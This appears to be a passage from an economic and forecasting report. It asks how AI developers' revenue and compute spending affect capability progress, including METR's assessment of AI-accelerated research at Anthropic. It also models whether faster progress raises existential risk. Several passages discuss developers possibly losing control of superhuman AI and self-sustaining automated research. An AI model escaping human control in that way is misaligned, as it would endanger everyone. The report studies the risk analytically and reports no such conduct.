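Every date would be earlier if the table included salaries and marketing. Investors could fund further growth in spending for some time after revenue stopped covering it. On the slowing path, with a bill that triples every year, the bill exceeds revenue by about $114 billion a year in late 2028, which investors might be willing to pay. A year later the gap is $1.5 trillion, more than all the US venture capital in Heninger and Kidd's comparison.

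On the stalled path, revenue would limit compute almost immediately, while on the fast path money might never be the main constraint. If the compute bill tripled every year until late 2030, it would reach $8.1 trillion a year, about 7% of today's world economy. Shortages of chips and electricity would almost certainly slow the growth of compute before then.

### When there is no more compute to buy

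Some people think those shortages already matter more than money. Advanced AI processors depend on a few chip factories and a few makers of fast memory, and new factories take years to build. Data centres also need connections to the power grid. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), the prospectus warns that permits, lawsuits and supply problems could delay those connections, and that chips and equipment could run short. Data centres also face local opposition. AIStockWire reports that eight towns in Ohio have voted to ban those above 25 megawatts.

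If supply is fixed, developers who earn more can only bid up the price. How much extra compute they get depends on how strongly suppliers respond. Suppose that a 1% higher price brings e% more compute onto the market. Then multiplying the industry's spending by s multiplies the quantity of compute by:

s^(e / (1 + e))

If e is 0, doubling spending doubles the price and buys no more compute. If e is 1, it buys 41% more compute, and if e is 4, it buys 74% more. The value of e is probably close to zero over a few months and much higher over several years, because suppliers then have time to build.

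In the third quarter, Anthropic needed more compute than it had booked, so it bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, about half of its compute spending that quarter. According to the prospectus, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, this compute cost "significantly more" than compute under long contracts. Total compute spending rose by 77% from the previous quarter. If short-notice compute cost 50% more than other compute (a hypothetical figure) and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, the quantity of compute rose by only about 47%.

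Some of that extra compute may also have come from a competitor. Bloomberg reported that about $5 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue came from Anthropic. SpaceX owns xAI, which trains its own frontier models. If xAI would otherwise have used that compute, Anthropic's spending moved it from one frontier developer to another without adding to the total. The transfer could still speed up progress if Anthropic uses the compute better than xAI would have, but a calculation based only on Anthropic's spending would overstate the effect.

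Anthropic tells investors that demand for advanced AI will be limited "principally by the availability of compute". It has a reason to stress scarcity, which makes enormous commitments look prudent. But it also paid extra for chips while holding $132 billion, which is strong evidence that it could not get as many as it wanted on ordinary terms.

This is a good argument that revenue has little effect on compute within a few months, but it is weaker over several years because suppliers decide what to build partly based on orders. Anthropic's purchase commitments, not counting leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the time of its amended prospectus. Suppliers would be much less willing to build the capacity for 2028 without customers who seem able to pay for it. Rental prices for chips should help show whether developers are limited by the supply of compute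 or by a lack of money or customers. Rising prices would mean that developers have money but can't find enough compute, while falling prices and idle data centres would mean that they have run out of money or customers.

### Customers and researchers share the chips

Serving a customer uses chips that could have run an experiment. Anthropic runs all its compute as "a single, shared resource", according to its prospectus, and does not explain how it divides that compute between customers and research. If Anthropic could not buy more compute, every new customer would slow its research, and revenue growth would have the opposite of the effect in premise 2.

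Tom's Hardware estimated the split from the accounts. Free access is a maximum in these figures and research a minimum:

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02B (44%) | $2.38B (27%) |
| Free access to Claude | $0.12B (5%) | $0.64B (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use | $1.20B (51%) | $5.93B (66%) |

Revenue grew fourteenfold between these periods and research compute grew about fivefold, but the share of compute used to serve customers fell. Heninger and Kidd mention an Epoch AI estimate that developers should use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and inference. Anthropic now uses far less than an equal share for paying customers' inference.

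The main reason is that serving customers became very profitable. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used for customers left Anthropic about $4.50 after it had paid for that compute, partner fees and marketing. Moving a chip from research to customers therefore reduced Anthropic's research immediately but earned enough to buy several chips later. This is a good exchange as long as Anthropic can buy those chips. If the shortage lasts for years, Anthropic will accumulate money it can't spend on chips, and the research will be delayed.

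The $4.50 is an average, and the next customer may bring in less. Anthropic's margins could also fall if rivals force it to cut prices. A developer that earned only slightly more from its customers than it spent on serving them would get almost no research money from them, even if its sales were large.

Less is known about how developers divide research compute between experiments and the training runs that produce finished models. Anthropic's accounts combine the two. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research, and a much smaller share went to the final training of the models it released. No equally detailed figures seem to be public for OpenAI in 2026, so Anthropic's split may not be typical.

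### Investment in the GATE model

Economists can also model AI investment without following any company's budget. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a model that Epoch AI published in 2025. It treats investment as a response to expected returns in the whole economy:

1. Society divides its output between consumption and investment, which includes chips, research into better hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings.
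2. Chips and research together determine effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in hardware and software.
3. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
4. Automating tasks raises output, which leaves more to invest.

A single imaginary planner, who knows how automation will turn out, chooses how much to invest each year to make people as well off as possible over the long run. With the default settings, the planner invests many times what companies were spending in 2025, because giving up some consumption early brings an enormous increase in output later. Economic growth then becomes far faster than anything in modern history, well before AI can do every task.

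These results depend heavily on how much effective compute it takes to automate all work. If the requirement is much higher, the rewards arrive later and the planner invests less at the start. The results also depend on how well automated tasks can substitute for tasks that still need people. If a few human tasks limit total output, automating the rest is worth much less. Adjustment costs, the extra cost of building quickly, stop the planner from building all the data centres at once. But a model of the whole economy can easily understate shortages of particular inputs, such as memory chips or grid connections.

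GATE doesn't model companies running out of cash, so its planner would keep investing if OpenAI's sales fell but the long-run value of automation stayed the same. Real investors don't know what automation will be worth or whether they will receive much of the benefit, since competitors and customers may take most of it. They look at revenue partly to estimate both. The gap between investment in GATE and actual investment is therefore some evidence that uncertainty reduces investment, and strong revenue growth could raise spending by reducing that uncertainty. The gap could also mean that GATE's assumptions about automation are wrong.

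### If the financing collapsed

A collapse could begin with customers or with lenders. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to keep paying for its compute even if its customers leave. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres. Musk's company competes with many of those firms to rent out compute, so his post is weak evidence that lenders had withdrawn.

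At first, losing customers might leave Anthropic with more compute for research. It has to pay for most of its chips whether or not anyone uses them, so chips that no longer served customers could run experiments. Before its stock-market listing, Anthropic also had nearly twice as much cash as it had to pay suppliers over the following year. OpenAI would probably have to cut back sooner, because its revenue covers less than half of its costs.

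If the shortfall lasted, developers would cancel whatever they could. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, but Anthropic could leave them on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. About $213.8 billion of its other commitments either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can already be ended. Almost all of this money falls due after September 2027, so a collapse would mostly remove compute that nobody has built yet.

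Suppliers that had borrowed to build for these customers could then fail, and their lenders would become more cautious about funding new data centres. The damage could spread well beyond AI. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI investment accounts for half of the growth in earnings per share among the large American companies in the S&P 500.

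But the chips already in data centres would still work, and whoever took them over would want to rent them out, even at a price too low to repay the original loans. If a surviving developer's budget fell by half and rental prices fell by 60%, it could rent 25% more compute than before. Cheap compute would soften the collapse for a few years, until the chips became outdated and fewer new ones replaced them.

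The survivors would probably be companies with other income. Google could pay for AI research with advertising revenue, and might buy chips or hire researchers from developers that failed. The industry would then have fewer frontier developers, though the largest might have as much compute as before.

A government could also pay some of the bill if it thought AI was important for national security. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic owes suppliers over a year is about 1% of what the US federal government spends annually, so a large state could afford to support one developer. If the bill tripled every year until 2030, it would reach trillions of dollars a year, which even a large state could not easily pay.

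## How much more spending speeds up AI capabilities

Premise 3 of the causal argument is that more spending makes AI capabilities advance faster, whether the money comes from customers, investors or a government. Spending very likely has some effect, since developers use the money to train larger models and test more ideas. But the size of the effect is uncertain, and it may be changing now that AI systems help with the research.

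### What money buys

Besides compute for training and experiments, developers need research labour, which used to come only from people and now comes partly from AI.

| Input | What it contributes | How quickly money buys more |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger training runs | Months if a supplier has spare chips, otherwise a year or more |
| Compute for experiments | Tests of new methods | The same |
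| Human researchers | Ideas, judgment, code | Slowly, because there are few experts |
| AI systems doing research | Code, analysis, some ideas | Almost at once, given a good enough model and chips to run it |

A developer can hire researchers away from a competitor within weeks, but this doesn't increase the total number of experts. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6x a year, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). OpenAI's research compute has grown roughly 3x a year.

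AI research labour can grow much faster than human research labour. Once a developer has a model good enough to do research, it can run as many copies as its chips can support. The developer can then use its compute for research labour as well as for training runs and experiments.

### A simple production function

Economists describe how inputs combine to make an output with a production function. A simple one for AI research is:

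speed of progress = k × C^a × L^b

Here C is compute, L is research labour and k is a constant. The exponents a and b determine how much each input matters. If a is 0.5, the speed of progress is proportional to the square root of compute, so doubling compute makes progress about 1.4 times as fast. Doubling the speed takes four times the compute. If b is also 0.5, doubling both compute and labour doubles the speed.

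This formula ignores that research tends to get harder. Once researchers have found the easy improvements, the same compute and labour produce smaller ones. A developer that doubled its compute once would speed up for a while and then slow down again. It would keep the progress it had made, but it would have to keep adding compute to maintain the faster pace. The growth of spending may therefore matter more than its level.

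### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied this idea to METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly the same rate. Their model has two equations:

time horizon = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C now includes only training compute, and E is compute for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, or how much developers get out of each unit of training compute. F can be any smooth function. The exponent λ determines how much running more experiments helps, and β determines how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

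If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate, usually within months. Compute growth therefore drives both parts of progress, directly through larger training runs and indirectly through experiments. If compute growth halved, the time horizon would double every fourteen months instead of every seven.

The researchers tested part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used much the same methods to train models of different sizes. Across 30 results, time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both families, by a factor of about 1.4 per doubling of compute. But the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

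They then used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute growth slows from about 2028. The table compares the resulting forecasts with a simple extension of the past trend:

| Milestone | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% success, if returns to compute diminish | 7 years |
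| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because AI reaches the easier ones before most of the slowdown.

In the model, if time horizons keep growing at the same rate as compute, doubling all research compute eventually doubles the time horizon, which is seven months of progress at the historical pace. The effect is smaller in a version that includes human researchers. With the exponents cited for OpenAI, doubling compute while staff numbers stay the same adds about four months of progress. Even in that version, halving compute growth would cut growth in the time horizon by about 45%.

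One weakness is the assumption that time horizons grew at a steady rate. *METR Time Horizons*, which predates METR's work at Anthropic, puts the growth at about 3x a year before 2024 and 10x a year more recently. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending. On this view, developers had found a productive new use for compute, but could expand it quickly only while its share of spending was small.

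A more serious weakness is that the main model leaves out research labour, so it excludes the possibility that AI researchers could keep improving algorithms without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecasts to the period before any such takeoff.

### Can researchers replace compute?

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily developers can substitute research labour for compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If it is 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

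The estimate was about 2.6 when compute was counted in ordinary units, and about zero when it was counted as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of the largest models.

The results disagree because ordinary compute got cheaper while experiments at the largest scale got more expensive. As the price of compute fell relative to salaries, developers bought far more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute and researchers could easily substitute for each other. But the largest models grew so fast that testing an idea at full scale cost more each year. Developers didn't replace those tests with more staff, which suggests that their researchers needed the tests.

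Suppose AI multiplies research labour by ten while compute stays the same, and that the two inputs start out equally important. Research becomes 4.6 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.6, 3.2 times as fast if it is 1, as in the simple production function above, and no faster if it is zero. Data from four companies can't determine which elasticity is right. The answer probably depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full scale, since AI researchers can run many small experiments even when compute is scarce.

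### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and Anthropic's spending on running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to extracts published by Zvi.

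METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The result depends partly on models that the public can't use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure is higher than Anthropic's earlier published estimate of 1.7x because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. Zvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate.

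METR attributes most of the current acceleration, at a guess about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists its researchers and does not yet work alone. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is different from the speed of a whole company. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions.

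METR gives reasons why its estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated real-world gains.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster.

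METR accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free usage and access to models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It has also criticised Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's estimate therefore deserves more trust than a company's claims about itself, but less than a study whose data anyone could examine.

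### How much of the speed-up money bought

In its assessment, METR ruled out only a faster rise in training compute. Training compute was still growing, and its growth contributed to progress, so the assessment does not show that compute no longer matters much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic used to gain 10 points a year on the index, 5 from larger training runs and 5 from better algorithms. It now gains 19 points a year, 5 from larger training runs and 14 from better algorithms, so all of the acceleration comes from algorithms. But if training compute stopped growing, the yearly gain would immediately fall to 14 points. It would probably fall further later if compute for experiments also stopped growing.

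Part of the fivefold rise in Anthropic's spending on research compute paid for AI agents to do research. METR saw how much, but the public accounts don't separate it out. Anthropic's customers paid for much of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI if the gains required thousands of agents running for weeks, but revenue contributed little if a few cheap agents produced most of them.

### The November forecasts

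Lifland and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project based their November forecasts largely on METR's assessment. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). In their August model, the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%, even with the most aggressive settings. The 1.7x estimate is uncertain because METR's assessment is. With the same 80% share, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.2x if total progress were 1.3 times as fast as before, and 2.4x if it were 3 times as fast.

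Lifland and colleagues stress that making all progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive. In the simple production function with both exponents at 0.5, speeding up progress that much with the same compute would require 2.9 times as much research labour.

Their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down, draws on several methods:

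| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only futures with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the rise in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the extra research speed-up per index point | July to December 2027 |
| Extending the automation of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that employees report | Mid-2028 |

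They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They acknowledge that their haste may have led to modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change their main conclusions. They also note that employees may exaggerate how much AI helps them, and that several of the simple extrapolations may be too slow because they ignore further acceleration from automation. The February date moves later if the model also has to match a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026. They could not confidently explain why their August model had been so wrong.

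That last problem makes the February date especially doubtful. If the August model failed because of a flaw in its structure, the simulated futures that match METR's estimate may share that flaw. The dates based on AI's skill at choosing research directions may share it too. That method is a simplified version of the same model, and the forecasters used the simulations to judge which settings for it were plausible. Some of the other methods also rely on data from Anthropic. If the true speed-up at Anthropic is closer to 1.3x, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

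### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Better AI makes research faster, which produces still better AI, but this may not become a runaway process because each round of improvement may be smaller than the last. In 2026 Tom Cunningham and other economists modelled whether this feedback could sustain an acceleration by itself.

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour can be adapted to give a rough answer. Suppose AI does all the research labour and the amount of compute is fixed. The strength of the feedback is then:

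r = (λ/β) × α × s

Here α is the weight of labour relative to experiments, and s is the number of times research labour doubles each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. Without more compute, progress keeps accelerating if r is above 1 and gradually slows if r is below 1.

The estimates cited for OpenAI are 0.95 for λ/β and 0.67 for α. If doubling efficiency only lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, s is 1 and r is about 0.64, so the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. For r to exceed 1, each doubling of efficiency would have to nearly triple the effective amount of research labour. That could happen if better algorithms also made the AI researchers more skilled. The exponents are rough estimates for one company, so the calculation doesn't rule out a runaway process.

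Even if the feedback, r, is below 1, it would make spending matter more. Extra compute would run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would let each chip run still more. If r is 0.64, increasing compute by 1% would eventually raise algorithmic efficiency by about 2.6%, compared with about 0.3% for a fixed number of human researchers. Revenue could therefore have its largest effect on progress when AI does most of the research but still needs more compute to keep accelerating.

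Sceptics doubt that the feedback is strong. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in September 2026 that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks was flat. METR's findings partly counter this, because they include unreleased models and show rapid progress at Anthropic. But they concern well-specified tasks, so AI could still be improving slowly at deciding what to investigate or interpreting confusing results.

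People who take the danger seriously had also expected a smaller speed-up. Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

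METR found no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that is likely to stop further progress over the next twelve months. It is not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding, which makes it harder for outsiders to evaluate than the rest of METR's work.

### When revenue matters and when it may not

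If compute limits progress and revenue pays for compute, the speed of AI progress depends heavily on the path of revenue. The table applies the compute-only model to the three illustrative revenue paths. It assumes that spending on research compute grows as fast as revenue, that each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before, and that time horizons grow as fast as compute. On the slowing path, revenue keeps growing 1.3x a year after 2030.

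| Revenue path | Growth in time horizon by late 2030 | Years for time horizon to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | About 310x | 3.2 |
| Slowing | 45x | 5.3 |
| Stalled | 8x | 8.9 |

The difference between the fast and stalled paths is almost six years. It would be smaller if chip shortages slowed the fast path, or if investors kept paying for more compute after revenue stalled.

If automated research can sustain its own acceleration, future revenue may matter little. A developer would need enough compute to start the process and keep it running for perhaps a year or two. Anthropic's $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026 would cover more than three years of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending. Slower sales in 2027 would then probably come too late to make much difference, even though earlier sales helped Anthropic reach that point.

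The evidence so far fits something in between, where AI speeds up research substantially but developers still need growing amounts of compute. If METR is right about how much AI is contributing, the second case is more plausible than it seemed a year ago. But a doubling of the pace over one year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising without more spending.

AI revenue growth slowed in autumn 2026, while capabilities improved faster. Earlier in the year, Todd asked in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether Anthropic could keep growing roughly 10x a year, which would speed up growth for the whole industry. By October, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about 2.6x a year, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

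This shows that research can speed up for a few months while sales growth slows, but it is weak evidence about what would happen over several years. METR's main figure covers a whole year, and revenue was growing faster than ever for much of that year. Anthropic had booked about half of its third-quarter compute in advance and had plenty of cash to buy the rest at short notice. The assessment did not include OpenAI, whose sales stalled in the autumn. Since Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead, slower sales in late 2026 might not reduce its research compute until late 2027 or 2028.

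## Whether faster progress makes catastrophe more likely

Premise 4 of the causal argument is that faster progress in AI makes an existential catastrophe more likely. People can reject this premise and still think AI is dangerous. They may think the danger will be the same whenever advanced AI arrives, or that waiting is dangerous too.

### Risk from waiting and risk from taking a step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, distinguish "state risk", which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, from "transition risk", which comes from taking a particular step. Nuclear war is a state risk. While rival countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year carries some chance of war, so twenty years are roughly twice as dangerous as ten. An example of transition risk is that developers might lose control of the first AI that is better than people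 at almost everything. If they get through that step safely, the danger from it is over.

Faster progress lowers state risk if it gets people out of a dangerous situation sooner. A vaccine that arrives ten years early means ten fewer years of exposure to the disease. Faster progress raises transition risk if people would have used the extra years to prepare, for example by learning how to control superhuman AI, and otherwise has no effect on it.

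### A worked illustration

Suppose dangerous AI arrives in T years, and safety researchers find adequate methods of controlling it at a steady rate of s a year. The chance that they have not found them in time is:

chance of being unprepared = exp(−sT)

If s is 0.1 (an invented figure), researchers have roughly a 10% chance of success each year. The chance of being unprepared is then 82% if dangerous AI arrives in two years and 55% if it arrives in six. If the arrival time halves, s has to double to leave the chance unchanged. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If the whole field sped up that much and kept up the pace, dangerous AI that would have arrived in six years would arrive in three, and the chance of being unprepared would rise from 55% to 74% if s stayed at 0.1.

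The same formula applies to the three revenue paths, using the dates from the compute-only model in the previous section. If AI becomes dangerous when its time horizon has grown 100-fold, the formula gives a 73% chance of being unprepared on the fast path, 59% on the slowing path and 41% on the stalled path.

Faster AI progress may also speed up safety research, and much of the disagreement about premise 4 is about how much. If 1% faster progress makes safety research f% faster, the chance of being unprepared rises by about sT × (1 − f) percent. If T is 2 and f is 0, the rise is 0.2%, the same as the invented figure for premise 4 in the report's first example. If T is 6 and f is still 0, it is 0.6%. If f is 1, speed makes no difference, and if f is above 1, faster progress makes people safer.

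Delay has a cost if other dangers threaten humanity in the meantime. The table assumes that being unprepared leads to an existential catastrophe 20% of the time, and that advanced AI, if it doesn't cause a catastrophe, puts an end to other existential risks such as nuclear war. It gives the total probability of catastrophe:

| Yearly risk from other causes | AI in 2 years | AI in 6 years | AI in 30 years | Safest arrival time |
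|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4% | 11.0% | 1.0% | As late as possible |
| 0.1% | 16.5% | 11.5% | 3.9% | 30 years |
| 1% | 18.0% | 16.2% | 26.7% | 8 years |
| 2% | 19.7% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 2 years |

Someone who thinks the world is already very dangerous therefore has a good reason to develop AI faster, even if doing so makes AI itself more dangerous. But the table's assumptions favor speed. If nuclear war would be just as likely after advanced AI arrived, developing it sooner would not avoid any of that risk.

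Nobody has measured s, f or the 20%. Measuring s would be especially hard because researchers don't agree on what would count as adequate safety methods. The value of s may also change over time. Most of the progress could come in the last few months, when researchers can study systems very similar to the dangerous ones, or research could get stuck on a hard problem for decades. Forecasters have more evidence about T, although their estimates still differ by many years.

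### How growth could make the world safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people who care about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster. In their simplest model, each level of technology has a hazard rate, the probability per year of an existential catastrophe. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future years, and the probability of survival is exp(−X).

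If technology advances twice as fast through a dangerous period, people spend half as long in it, so the total risk of catastrophe falls. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain whatever the speed of progress. In this model, faster progress can therefore lower the risk but can't raise it. Reversing progress doesn't help. The world may have been safer in 1924, but returning to the technology of that time would mean living through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

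This model doesn't explain why the hazard rate should ever fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a government that can pay for safety:

hazard rate = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which also sets how much society could consume, and x is the share of that amount it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by monitoring for pandemics or banning a profitable but dangerous technology. The exponents α and β determine how strongly technology and consumption affect the hazard rate.

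As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and their lives become more valuable to them, so they become willing to give up a larger share of consumption for safety. The hazard rate rises at first, when people are too poor to spend much on reducing it, and falls later. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one in models of pollution.

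How quickly the hazard rate falls depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but if γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the last and well-being has an upper limit. In this model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider realistic.

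They illustrate the model with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today, which starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, mostly because humanity skips ten years of risk at a little over 0.1% a year.

For faster growth to be sure of lowering total risk in this model, several conditions have to hold:

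- The danger comes from having technologies rather than from developing them.
- All technologies speed up together, including those that make people safer.
- Society could lower the hazard rate by spending all its extra output on safety, which requires β to be larger than α.
- Governments eventually balance safety against consumption reasonably well.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider the case where development itself is dangerous, making the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time needed to make the same progress, so it multiplies the total risk by 2^(ζ−1). This raises the total risk by 41% if ζ is 1.5, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and lowers it by 29% if ζ is 0.5. The exp(−sT) illustration behaves as if ζ were about 1.2 when dangerous AI is two years away and faster progress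 does nothing for safety research.

A good government response makes speed less dangerous, because faster progress gives people a reason to spend more on safety. With the values of β and γ in the paper's example, a brief acceleration lowers risk unless ζ is above 5. But that threshold applies only once society has started giving up consumption for safety, which has not happened yet in the example, so the threshold today is still 1. The higher threshold also assumes that a single safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, which is true of testing wastewater for new viruses but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy.

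Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) take a somewhat more qualified position in the December 2025 version of the paper, concluding that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that there can be a limit to how fast growth should be if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous.

### How much risk would be worth taking

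Even if faster AI progress does raise the probability of catastrophe, the benefits might be worth it. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year instead of 2%. He also considers AI that makes consumption infinite immediately, and AI that doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

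| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and doubled life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The acceptable risk falls steeply as γ rises because extra wealth can raise well-being only up to a limit. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a person's yearly consumption. If γ is 2 and a year of life today is worth 6 units of well-being, a year with infinite consumption is worth only 7. Gaining one-sixth more well-being justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of losing everything. Jones's figure of 7.1% is half that because ordinary growth would eventually provide part of the gain anyway.

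This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, since extinction and disease both take away years of life. The results therefore depend heavily on how much AI improves medicine. When γ is 2, giving much more weight to the future lowers the risk people would accept for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it from 30% to 91% if it does.

None of these figures bears directly on premise 4. Jones assumes that the risk is the same whenever people adopt AI, and asks only whether they should take that risk, though he mentions that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered. An online extension of his model, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option of a pause for safety work. A correction to its code in August 2025 showed that a pause is best in some cases where the original results had shown that not pausing was best.

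Jones's numbers also help estimate how a delay would affect people alive today. If AI would cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, each year without it raises everyone's chance of dying by 0.5 percentage points. In the illustration above, delaying dangerous AI from two years to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 1.6 percentage points. Because that reduction exceeds the added risk of dying without AI, the delay is worth it even for people who care only about those now alive. Another year's delay would no longer be worth it once dangerous AI was about 14 years away.

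Spending on safety is another way to lower the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person.

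How much to spend on AI safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones's rough calculation multiplies three cautious guesses. If 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its value, the risk is 1%, and an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, the best amount to spend is about 1.8% of GDP (0.01 × 0.01 × 180). In the baseline of his full model, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best amount is then 15.8% of GDP a year. When Jones varies the assumptions at random, the best amount averages more than 8% but is sometimes zero. He gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

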